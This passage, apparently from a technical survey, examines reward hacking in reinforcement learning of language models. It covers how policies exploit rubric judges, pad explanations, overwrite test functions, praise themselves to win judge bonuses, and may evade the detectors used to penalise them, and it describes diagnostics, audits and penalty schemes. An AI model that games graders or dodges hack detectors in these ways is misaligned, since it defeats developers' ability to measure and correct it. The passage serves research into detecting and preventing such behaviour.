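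With α at 1, as Wang and colleagues set it for Qwen2.5-7B, this λ is large. Suppose three of four answers are right at the start of training, so λ is 3.12. Two right answers with a conciseness score of 1 earn 4.12 each, a right answer with a score of 0.1 earns 1.31, and the wrong answer earns 0. The mean is 2.39, so the wordy right answer gets a normalized advantage of −0.60, and training makes it less likely. At this λ, a strategy that moved from the lowest conciseness score to the highest could lose about two thirds of its accuracy and still earn more reward.

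The two adjustments, s and d, also have less effect than they appear to. In groups where every answer is right, λ cancels, so s and d have no effect in those groups, where only the conciseness score matters.

In practice, the policy did not make such an extreme trade. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 39.3% | 745 |
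| Verifier plus a cosine length reward | 33.7% | 463 |
| Verifier plus Kimi k1.5's length reward | 35.9% | 424 |
| Gated conciseness score | 42.5% | 597 |

A program computes both length rewards from token counts. They shortened responses the most but reduced accuracy. On Llama3.1-8B, the cosine reward produced responses averaging nine tokens, enough for an answer but not for any reasoning. The conciseness score cut response length on the same model by 39%, to 425 tokens, and accuracy was half a point higher than with the verifier alone.

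The 8.1% accuracy gain that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B is relative, and equals 3.2 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from AMC-23, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems, and the rest comes from science questions. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and by 1.5 points on OlympiadBench. The evidence that responses became shorter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model improved at mathematics.

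Replacing the gate with a weighted sum lowered the verifier's reward on validation problems by 9.8%, which shows that the gate mattered. But the researchers didn't test a gated token count, so the experiments don't show how much the learned scorer adds to the gate's effect. Accuracy and token counts also don't measure whether a reader could still follow the shorter solutions.

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that their reward makes training updates less noisy. It assumes that right answers tend to have higher conciseness scores. If a is the weight on conciseness, their derivation changes the variance of the updates by up to

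k₁a² + 2k₂a

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants and k₂ grows with the covariance between correctness and conciseness. This expression is lowest at a = −k₂/k₁, and the proof uses that value to show that the variance falls. But the value is negative, while the actual reward gives conciseness a positive weight. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5, for example, a weight of −0.5 lowers the variance by 0.25, while a weight of +0.5 raises it by 0.75. Taken at face value, the derivation supports penalising conciseness.

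Their second proposition, on faster convergence, relies on the first. Even a sound proof would only address how efficiently training raises the reward, which can happen even if the conciseness score is flawed.

### Rubric training with weak and strong judges

Answers to medical and scientific questions often need several qualities at once, so developers write a rubric for each prompt and have a judge score responses against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how policies exploit this kind of reward. The rubric score was the whole reward in their experiments, with no verifier, so the results do not show how a hybrid reward behaves.

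The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel's reward, which was not used in training, credited a criterion only if all three models marked it as met. On responses from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

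To track hacking during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The measure is:

Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

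With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate in the weak-judge medical setting also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A high rate alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. Random marking errors also produce newly credited criteria, which may explain much of the 39% at the start. If real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of new credits even if the policy hasn't learned any new way to exploit the judge. The gap between the two rewards is stronger evidence of exploitation. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step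 450, still above its starting value, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts, using a score that weights passes and failures equally. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge scored about 80, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct.

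The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected. In 36% of cases, the judge had given credit when the response met only part of a criterion, such as making a recommendation without its second condition. In 35%, it had credited a claim or explanation that the response never gave. In 29%, it had accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Developers could prevent some errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria into single requirements.

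### A diagnostic from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

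Δ = average(ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to 0 means the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write after reading the rubric.

Across checkpoints, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in the four runs, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other in every run. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint each time, so it never indicated that training should stop. In the weak-judge runs, a developer who watched the gap could have stopped training near the peak in the panel's reward without running the panel.

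In a check on this method, the untrained policy could read the medical rubrics, and its responses earned a panel reward of 0.75, about twice the 0.38 that the weak-judge run reached without them. The model could already write much of what the rubrics listed, so training may have partly taught it to guess which items a rubric would contain.

The gap measures progress toward responses that follow the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, although other measures showed the responses were getting worse.

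### When the rubric omits a fault

For that run, the panel compared responses from the trained and untrained policies. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. The table includes the same comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

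| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness rose while factual correctness and conciseness fell. The rubrics themselves rewarded this shift, so more accurate marking would not have prevented it. About 90% of their weight went to what a response should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% went to errors or faults it should avoid. During training, the policy's score on what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to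 5,778 characters.

A stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. But all four policies ended with a lower rating than the model they started from, so better marking did not make up for what the rubrics left out.

The fall in factual correctness partly reflects length. The rating scale is based on the number of false claims, and the panel is instructed to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. As the policy met more of the criteria for included content, its responses contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A patient may still be worse off with five false statements than with two, even if the longer answer contains more true ones. For developers, though, the pattern suggests limiting length before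 trying to make each claim more accurate.

In the strong-judge run, the HealthBench rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.32, which Mahmoud and colleagues treat as outside evidence that the policy improved. But the panel's ratings without the rubric fell slightly on HealthBench too. A second rubric can have the same omissions as the first, so it is a weak test of whether a policy has exploited them.

### What a correctness check would change

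The developers could have added a verifier and given the rubric score only to responses that passed it. On a science question with a numerical answer, a response with the wrong number would then earn nothing, however complete it looked. The verifier would not check the claims surrounding that number, and it would be of little use for medical advice, which often has no single reference answer.

The verifier would not stop a model from padding its answers, because the rubric would still rank correct answers against each other, and a longer one could meet more criteria. A program could count the extra words, but only if the developer made length part of the reward.

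*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, trains a policy to answer questions about images, using a rubric whose criteria are split between a program and a judge. For criteria with a definite value, such as a time or the position of an object, a language model extracts the value from the response and the program compares it with the target. The judge marks the other criteria. A response gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail can't compensate for a serious error.

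The researchers hide the target from the extracting model so that it can't copy the right value into its output. They also hide the image from both the extractor and the judge, which might otherwise solve the problem themselves and credit the response. Letting the models see everything raised the false-positive rate on responses without a final answer from 11.5% to 15.7%, and replacing the program with a judge raised it to 15.1%. Neither change affected accuracy on ordinary responses much.

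The program still depends on a learned model for its input. On responses written to deceive the system, false positives were more common for the criteria that a program checked (21.4%) than for those that the judge marked (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, so the difference doesn't show that judges are safer. Replacing the program with a judge raised the overall false-positive rate on these responses from 18.0% to 21.2%.

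Across three training sets, the method beat ordinary training with a verifier by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. These benchmarks mainly score answers, so they don't measure whether the policy exploited the criteria left to the judge.

### When the program misses the quality of the answer

In instruction following, the programmatic check can fail to measure answer quality. In the earlier experiments by Yoon and colleagues, training on checkable constraints made policies better at meeting those constraints but worse at answering the request. They also compared three released OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In every case, the later version met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. That training stage included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

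Quality also fell on prompts whose constraints the model already met before training. Across the five model configurations in their own experiments, quality fell by 2.05 points out of 10 on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. Losses were greatest for constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the untrained models, and responses to those prompts became much shorter.

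A learned score can penalise such answers. To do this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) combined the verifier's reward with a preference reward model in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They also introduced IFBench, the benchmark of checkable constraints that Yoon and colleagues used, and found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and generalise poorly to others.

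The judge-based bonus that Yoon and colleagues tested follows this approach. Its threshold was the judge's average score on the training data, and the judge rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity together. The bonus protected answer quality as measured by the same grading prompt, but results were weaker on three other benchmarks, which use rubrics to assess a wider range of instructions. With the larger of two judges, Tülu 3 8B received the highest quality rating of its three bonus runs, yet it scored below the untrained model on six of the nine measures from these benchmarks. Qwen3-4B did better with the same judge, beating its untrained version on five of the nine. Many of the differences are small, but they suggest that gains in a judge's ratings carry over only partly to other tests.

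The fixed-range likelihood bonus, which uses no judge, did better on these benchmarks. Across five models and nine measures, it beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verifier alone beat them in 14. On prompts that the model passed both before and after training, quality rose by 0.01 points.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IFDecorator* that adding a preference reward trades off instruction following against general ability without addressing the cause of the hacking. They use a language model to check whether a response fulfils the user's intent, and they add trip wires to detect hacking directly. The intent check is narrower than a general preference score, which may make its errors easier to find. But it is still a learned judgement, so a policy can learn to pass the check without doing what the user wants.

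### Training solutions to be easy to check

Prover-verifier games train for readability in a way that relies less on taste, because they tie it to whether a reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small learned verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played the helpful role and wrong when it played the other role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the process.

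Over successive rounds, the learned verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful solutions in limited time also became more accurate, even though training had used a model in their place. This is unusually good evidence for a learned style score, because the researchers tested it on the human readers it was meant to help.

The helpful role's hybrid reward uses known answers to check correctness and a learned score in place of a reader's judgment. The other role produces a steady supply of attractive responses that are known to be bad, which the conciseness scorer and the rubric judges lacked. Cooper's altered solutions later served a similar purpose. Both methods need reference answers, so neither transfers easily to medical advice or essays. Checking final answers also catches only some kinds of bad reasoning.

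### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

To score how readable reasoning is, a grader has to read it. The conciseness scorer reads the whole solution, and a PRM reads every step. Developers may also want to read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is cheating on its task. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) review evidence that training pressure on the chain of thought can make it less informative about misconduct. They also find that a flawed reward on the output alone can have a similar effect.

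One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that the policy isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning look helpful. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary. A reward on the summary can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

A grader given only the summary, however, can't penalise an invalid step that the summary leaves out, and it can't make the chain of thought easier to read. Where readability matters, a developer can have the policy write a worked solution after its private reasoning and apply the conciseness score, the rubric or the PRM to that solution alone.

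## Measuring whether a hybrid reward is being hacked

The policy may still learn to exploit the graders no matter what text a developer lets them read, and a training curve of the total reward won't show whether it has. The sum V + λS can rise because the policy gets more answers right, because its answers improve in ways that the learned score S measures well, or because it has learned to trigger errors in S. V can also rise because the policy fools the verifier, as the policies trained on the train puzzles did.

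### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can separate these causes with a few measurements at regular checkpoints:

1. Set aside a fixed group of prompts that training never uses, and sample responses to them at each checkpoint. Otherwise a change in the training prompts can look like a change in the policy.
2. Record V and S separately for every response, before any weighting or normalisation.
3. Rescore a sample of responses with an independent reference that training never uses, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. For V, the reference can be a person who checks answers that the verifier accepted.
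4. Compare S with the reference among accepted answers only.
5. Track length, number of steps and repetition.

The invented log below describes a policy trained on V + 0.2S, where S is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of the reasoning. The reference is a different judge, and people check 200 of the accepted answers at each checkpoint. Repetition is the share of four-word phrases that have already appeared in the response.

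| Training step | Total | V | S, all answers | S, accepted | Reference, accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Words / steps | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 98% | 220 / 6 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 98% | 225 / 6 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 97% | 240 / 7 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 97% | 390 / 12 | 8% |
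| 400 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 88% | 610 / 19 | 21% |

The total rises on every line, but for different reasons.

By step 100, nearly all of the gain comes from V. The average S has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.54, although the reasoning hasn't improved. Accepted answers score 0.62 and rejected ones 0.42 at both checkpoints. The average rises only because more answers are now accepted, so the comparison uses accepted answers alone.

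At step 200, S among accepted answers has risen by 0.08 and the reference by 0.07, while length has barely changed, so the policy's reasoning has probably improved.

At step 300, V and the reference are flat, but S has jumped by 0.15. Responses are 60% longer, with nearly twice as many steps. The policy is now exploiting S, but the total has risen by only 0.03, so a developer watching the total might have concluded that training was levelling off.

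The last line shows damage to both terms. The reference has fallen to 0.52, below its starting value, while S is close to its maximum. V has risen by 4 points, but only 88% of accepted answers are right, down from 97%, so the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 68% to 65%. With 200 checked answers per line, the drop from 97% to 88% is well outside sampling error, but the drop from 68% to 65% is within it.

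Comparing only accepted answers can also mislead. As the policy improves, it solves harder problems, whose solutions may be longer or less tidy, so the average S can fall without any change in how the policy writes. A developer can correct for this by comparing scores only on prompts that the policy solves at both checkpoints.

The reference must also have different faults from S. In experiments described below, a policy learned to praise its own answers because its training judge rewarded this. On IFBench, where programs check the constraints, it scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the faulty reward. On ArenaHard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other 8.5, so a developer who used only ArenaHard would have seen an improvement.

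### A gap that stays constant

A difference between the training reward and the reference doesn't by itself show that the policy is learning to hack. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

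The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was about the same at the end of training as in the first few steps. In two other model families, it stayed flat or declined. On new tasks, the copy trained on the larger test set scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the original tests. The untrained models had already written the same wrong programs, so the weak tests mostly rewarded existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones. These were small models trained for 400 steps, and a longer run might give different results.

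A constant gap therefore suggests that the grader is lenient, while a growing one suggests that the policy is learning to exploit it. Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

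The reference was far from perfect, though. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and confirmed only about 48% as wrong.

### Training with a known process reward

For most kinds of reasoning, researchers cannot compute the true quality of every response, so they must rely on another imperfect grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can exactly score the reasons for an answer.

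The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to check them all. The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason for each decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

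The policy writes an explanation that cites some of the features. The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall C, the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers:

F₁ = 2PC / (P + C)

Small deductions apply for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites only those three features scores 1. One that cites eight features, including those three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.375, so it scores 0.55.

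The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several degraded versions of it. They also scored every response with the exact reward. One degraded version, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Adding features cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so this proxy does not penalize padding.

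The policy learned to pad. On 96 held-out cases, the sufficiency proxy ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The table gives the main results, and cells with two numbers show two runs.

| Training reward | True reward after training (0.731 before) | Steps with no learning signal, of 150 | Features cited, start to end |
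|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact, with each citation misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Exact formula, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

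In the first sufficiency run, the policy padded its explanations by citing more features, even as they shrank from 65 words to 57. Developers who tracked only word count would have missed this hack.

The check on the decision alone failed differently. Almost every response stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps, all responses within each group got the same reward and the model learned nothing. Developers add a learned score to avoid this uniform-group problem.

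The aggregate score could also hide the damage. On real access policies that were not in its training data, the padding model had the highest F₁ of any version, 0.779. Citing nearly everything gave it a recall of 0.965, which outweighed its precision of 0.702. Each quality that a reference combines therefore needs its own entry in the log, as V and S do.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

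The researchers also asked whether a developer could have predicted these results before training. They wrote explanations with known sets of citations and measured two properties of each degraded reward.

Selection error is the probability that the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy and 0.504, about chance, for the check on the decision alone. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calls a reward optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. The gap, which is the average reward minus the average true value, is positive for an optimistic reward and negative for a pessimistic one.

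Selection error matters because GRPO learns from reward differences within a group. One degraded reward, whose gate was missing a rule, was 0.619 at the end of one run, when the true reward was 0.875. It scored nearly everything too low but ranked explanations almost correctly, so training was unharmed.

Sign matters because of what each kind of error reinforces. An optimistic reward can pay for a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, such as padding. A pessimistic one mostly withholds credit for good work, which wastes training without giving the policy a new target. Across 13 runs, the researchers fitted the loss in true reward, compared with training on the exact reward, as

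loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that had a learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

The language-model reader, for example, had a selection error of 0.090 on the training gates and was slightly pessimistic, and 83% of its steps had a signal. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.06 for this reader, compared with about 0.13 for an optimistic reward with the same selection error. The actual result was 0.865, only 0.006 below the average for the exact reward.

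That result counts against the claim that policies soon exploit every learned term. Before training, the researchers had informally expected hacking, because the language model had given the untrained policy's responses an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731. But this was a single run, and the language model only identified which features an explanation cited. A program then calculated the score. A judge that rates the overall quality of a proof has much more room for error.

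The losses were smaller when the researchers repeated the study with different training software, two models and several numerical settings. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The coefficients fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic rewards still did more harm for the same selection error, but a developer can't use the formula to predict how much a new reward will lower the true reward. All the evidence comes from short runs of models with about 4 billion parameters on one kind of task.

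A developer could easily adapt the audit to a hybrid reward by taking correct solutions and making worse versions that keep the final answer. The worse versions could add padding, repeat a step or insert an invalid step, such as the struck-out digits in the marble response. Both solutions in each pair should pass the verifier, so that any difference in reward comes from S alone. If S scores the worse version higher in 40 of 200 pairs, its selection error is 0.20. This result covers only the faults that the developer thought to include.

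### Planted biases and automated detectors

Another way to study hacking is to build a known fault into the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b

J_clean is a judge's ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm conversational tone, self-praise and a three-part format. The setup had no verifier, so J_clean is used as a proxy for the true reward, although that judge presumably has faults too.

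The experiments tested each feature on instruction-following and medical prompts. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The start of hacking was defined as the first step at which two measures both crossed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature.

The step at which hacking began was related to how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses. Hacking began earliest, at step 68, with the conversational tone on medical prompts (ratio 1.02), and latest, at step 478, with self-praise on instruction-following prompts (ratio 0.53). A likely reason is that training reinforces a harmless-looking feature along with the good answers that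 contain it, until the feature is common enough to earn its bonus reliably.

In three of the six runs, hacking began after step 150, which is where the runs with the exact process reward ended. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the late starts are a reason for caution about the run in which a language model read the citations without harm, because a policy that shows no hacking early in training may still learn it later.

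Wang and colleagues then tested whether automated detectors could find the hacking from the training log alone. The detectors saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and, in most cases, the combined score, but not the separate clean and biased scores. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears, and searches for the step where it began. The table compares it with general coding agents given the same log, and with monitors that judged a few responses from each of 16 steps in isolation.

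| Detector | Hacked runs flagged | Average distance from the true start, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| Coding agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 72, in the runs it flagged |
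| Step-by-step monitor that also saw scores | 3 of 6 | 100, in the runs it flagged |

The isolated monitors probably failed because each hack looked normal on its own. For example, a medical answer that ends by inviting the reader to ask more questions is suspicious only when nearly every high-scoring answer ends that way and earlier answers didn't.

These detection rates are encouraging, but all six runs contained a planted hack, so they don't show how often the agents would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus would have been an obvious way to test this. The specialised agent also sometimes found the right step but gave the wrong explanation. When the judge favoured an invitation to ask questions, the agent attributed the problem to growing length, although its evidence included the invitation. A developer would need to read that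 evidence before repairing the judge. Each planted fault was also a single feature that a program can count, and a mixture of subtler biases would be harder to find.

### Using correctness labels to correct the update

Detectors like these can work only because they use outside knowledge of what a good answer looks like. Moya and colleagues prove that any alarm computed from a log of prompts, responses and verifier results alone has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, because the log is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

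An audit shows whether an accepted answer is actually right. Moya and colleagues use audits both to measure the policy's errors and to change its updates. The obvious way to change them, adding an update that makes audited errors less likely, can also make right answers less likely because the same weights produce both.

The remedy is to remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate grows. Suppose a policy has two adjustable weights. Acceptance rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and accepted errors rise fastest in the direction (0.5, −0.5). Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so subtracting the second direction from the first gives the direction in which accepted right answers rise fastest, (0.5, 0.5).

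The plain correction, (−0.5, 0.5), is the reverse of the error direction. A small step of size μ along it lowers errors and acceptance by 0.5μ each and leaves right answers unchanged. Removing the part of the correction that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.5). A step of size μ along this direction lowers errors by 0.25μ and raises right answers by 0.25μ, so the correction now replaces wrong answers with right ones.

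For errors to fall overall, the correction must still reduce them by more than the verifier's reward increases them. In this example, an ordinary update along (1, 0) raises errors by 0.5, so μ must exceed 2.

The method worked well on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of answers correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when a random quarter were audited, 95.2% were correct. The digit task is a favourable case because a program can supply the labels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training scored about 5.3 million responses. If the verifier had accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would have required about 660,000 labels.

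Smaller samples can work in principle, but they make the correction noisier. A developer who audits one accepted answer in four must count each error found four times to represent the ones missed. At one in a hundred, each error must count a hundred times, and a single unlucky sample can send an update in the wrong direction. Wrong labels would also weaken the correction.

The theory covers a fixed verifier that returns 0 or 1 and never rejects a correct answer, but part of it carries over to a continuous learned score S. For every response, S = U + E, where U is the true quality and E is the error, so the same equation holds for their averages. If a correction lowers the average error without changing how much average S grows, it must raise average quality by as much as it lowers the error.

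But auditors would have to rate quality as well as label answers right or wrong. Two careful people may agree that an answer is 1/4 and still disagree about whether its explanation deserves 0.6 or 0.8. The developer would also have to audit more kinds of responses. If a verifier never rejects a right answer, only the answers it accepts need audits. S can score any response too high or too low, so responses with low scores would need audits as well as those with high ones.

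It's also less clear that a developer should protect the growth of S. When a verifier accepts every right answer, a policy that always answers correctly gets the highest possible reward, but the responses with the highest S may be the ones with the largest errors. Beyond some point, S would have to fall for quality to improve, and a correction that preserves the growth of S would prevent that improvement.

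### Penalising a detected hack or discarding it

A developer who has a detector may want to use it in training. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways to do this. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to programming problems, and a loophole let its code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After training without protection, it hacked in 79%.

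One remedy subtracted a penalty from the reward of every response that the detector flagged. The other, called screening, discarded flagged responses so that they had no effect on the update. The researchers tested both remedies with an exact detector, copies of it that were wrong 10% or 30% of the time, a probe that read the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge. They trained three models with each combination of remedy and detector.

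| | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Final hacking rate with the exact detector | about 0% | 0.9% |
| Runs that ended with hacking above 20%, all detectors | 1 | 4 |
| Coding performance at equal detector accuracy | Lower | 2.3 points higher |

Even with a perfect detector, screening let through a few responses that replaced the test function. These responses also solved the problem correctly, so they didn't count as hacks. They stayed in training and continued to reinforce the behavior.

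A more basic weakness of screening is that any hack the detector misses still gets the full reward, so training makes it more likely. Screening reduces the number of hacks that receive credit, while a penalty can make hacking a losing strategy on average. When screening leaves few responses in an update, the missed hacks can also dominate that update.

The penalty for a detected hack has to be large enough that hacking earns less on average than an honest wrong answer. In one run, a correct solution earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and a detected hack lost 3. The detector caught 90% of hacks. A caught hack kept 0.5 points and a missed one kept 3.5, so hacks averaged 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Training therefore reinforced the hack, and it spread. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

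This calculation leaves out false alarms on honest wrong answers. If the detector catches a share d of hacks and wrongly flags a share a of honest answers, hacking earns less than an honest wrong answer only when

penalty > 3 / (d − a)

The penalty must exceed 3.75 when d is 0.9 and a is 0.1, and 7.5 when d is 0.7 and a is 0.3. At a penalty of 7.5, a right answer that the detector wrongly flags scores 4.5 points below a wrong answer that it leaves alone, and many updates would therefore discourage good code. This may be why weaker detectors damaged coding performance.

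Overall accuracy poorly predicted how well the penalty prevented hacking. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, and its penalty gave some protection. The probe was about 80% accurate, and none of the three models trained with its penalty learned to hack, while one of the three trained with the 90% accurate detector's penalty did. That detector's errors were random and the probe's were not, so the different results may come from which responses each one missed.

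A penalty from a probe or judge adds another learned term to the reward. If D is 1 for a flagged response, the reward becomes V + λS minus the penalty times D, and the policy can raise it by hacking in ways the probe or judge doesn't flag. Screening creates similar pressure toward undetected hacks, because only those hacks influence the update.

The experiments provide some evidence that the policies learned to evade detection, but the researchers consider the number of runs too small to establish this. In runs where hacking took hold, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the first ten training steps to the last ten, while it changed little in runs without hacking. The judge was worse at assessing long responses, and in one screening run responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens on average as the judge's accuracy fell.

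A detector used in training can't also serve as an independent measure of hacking. If the policy learns to evade it, the detector flags fewer responses, just as it would if the policy had stopped hacking. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a second detector, or a sample of human checks, that never influences the reward.
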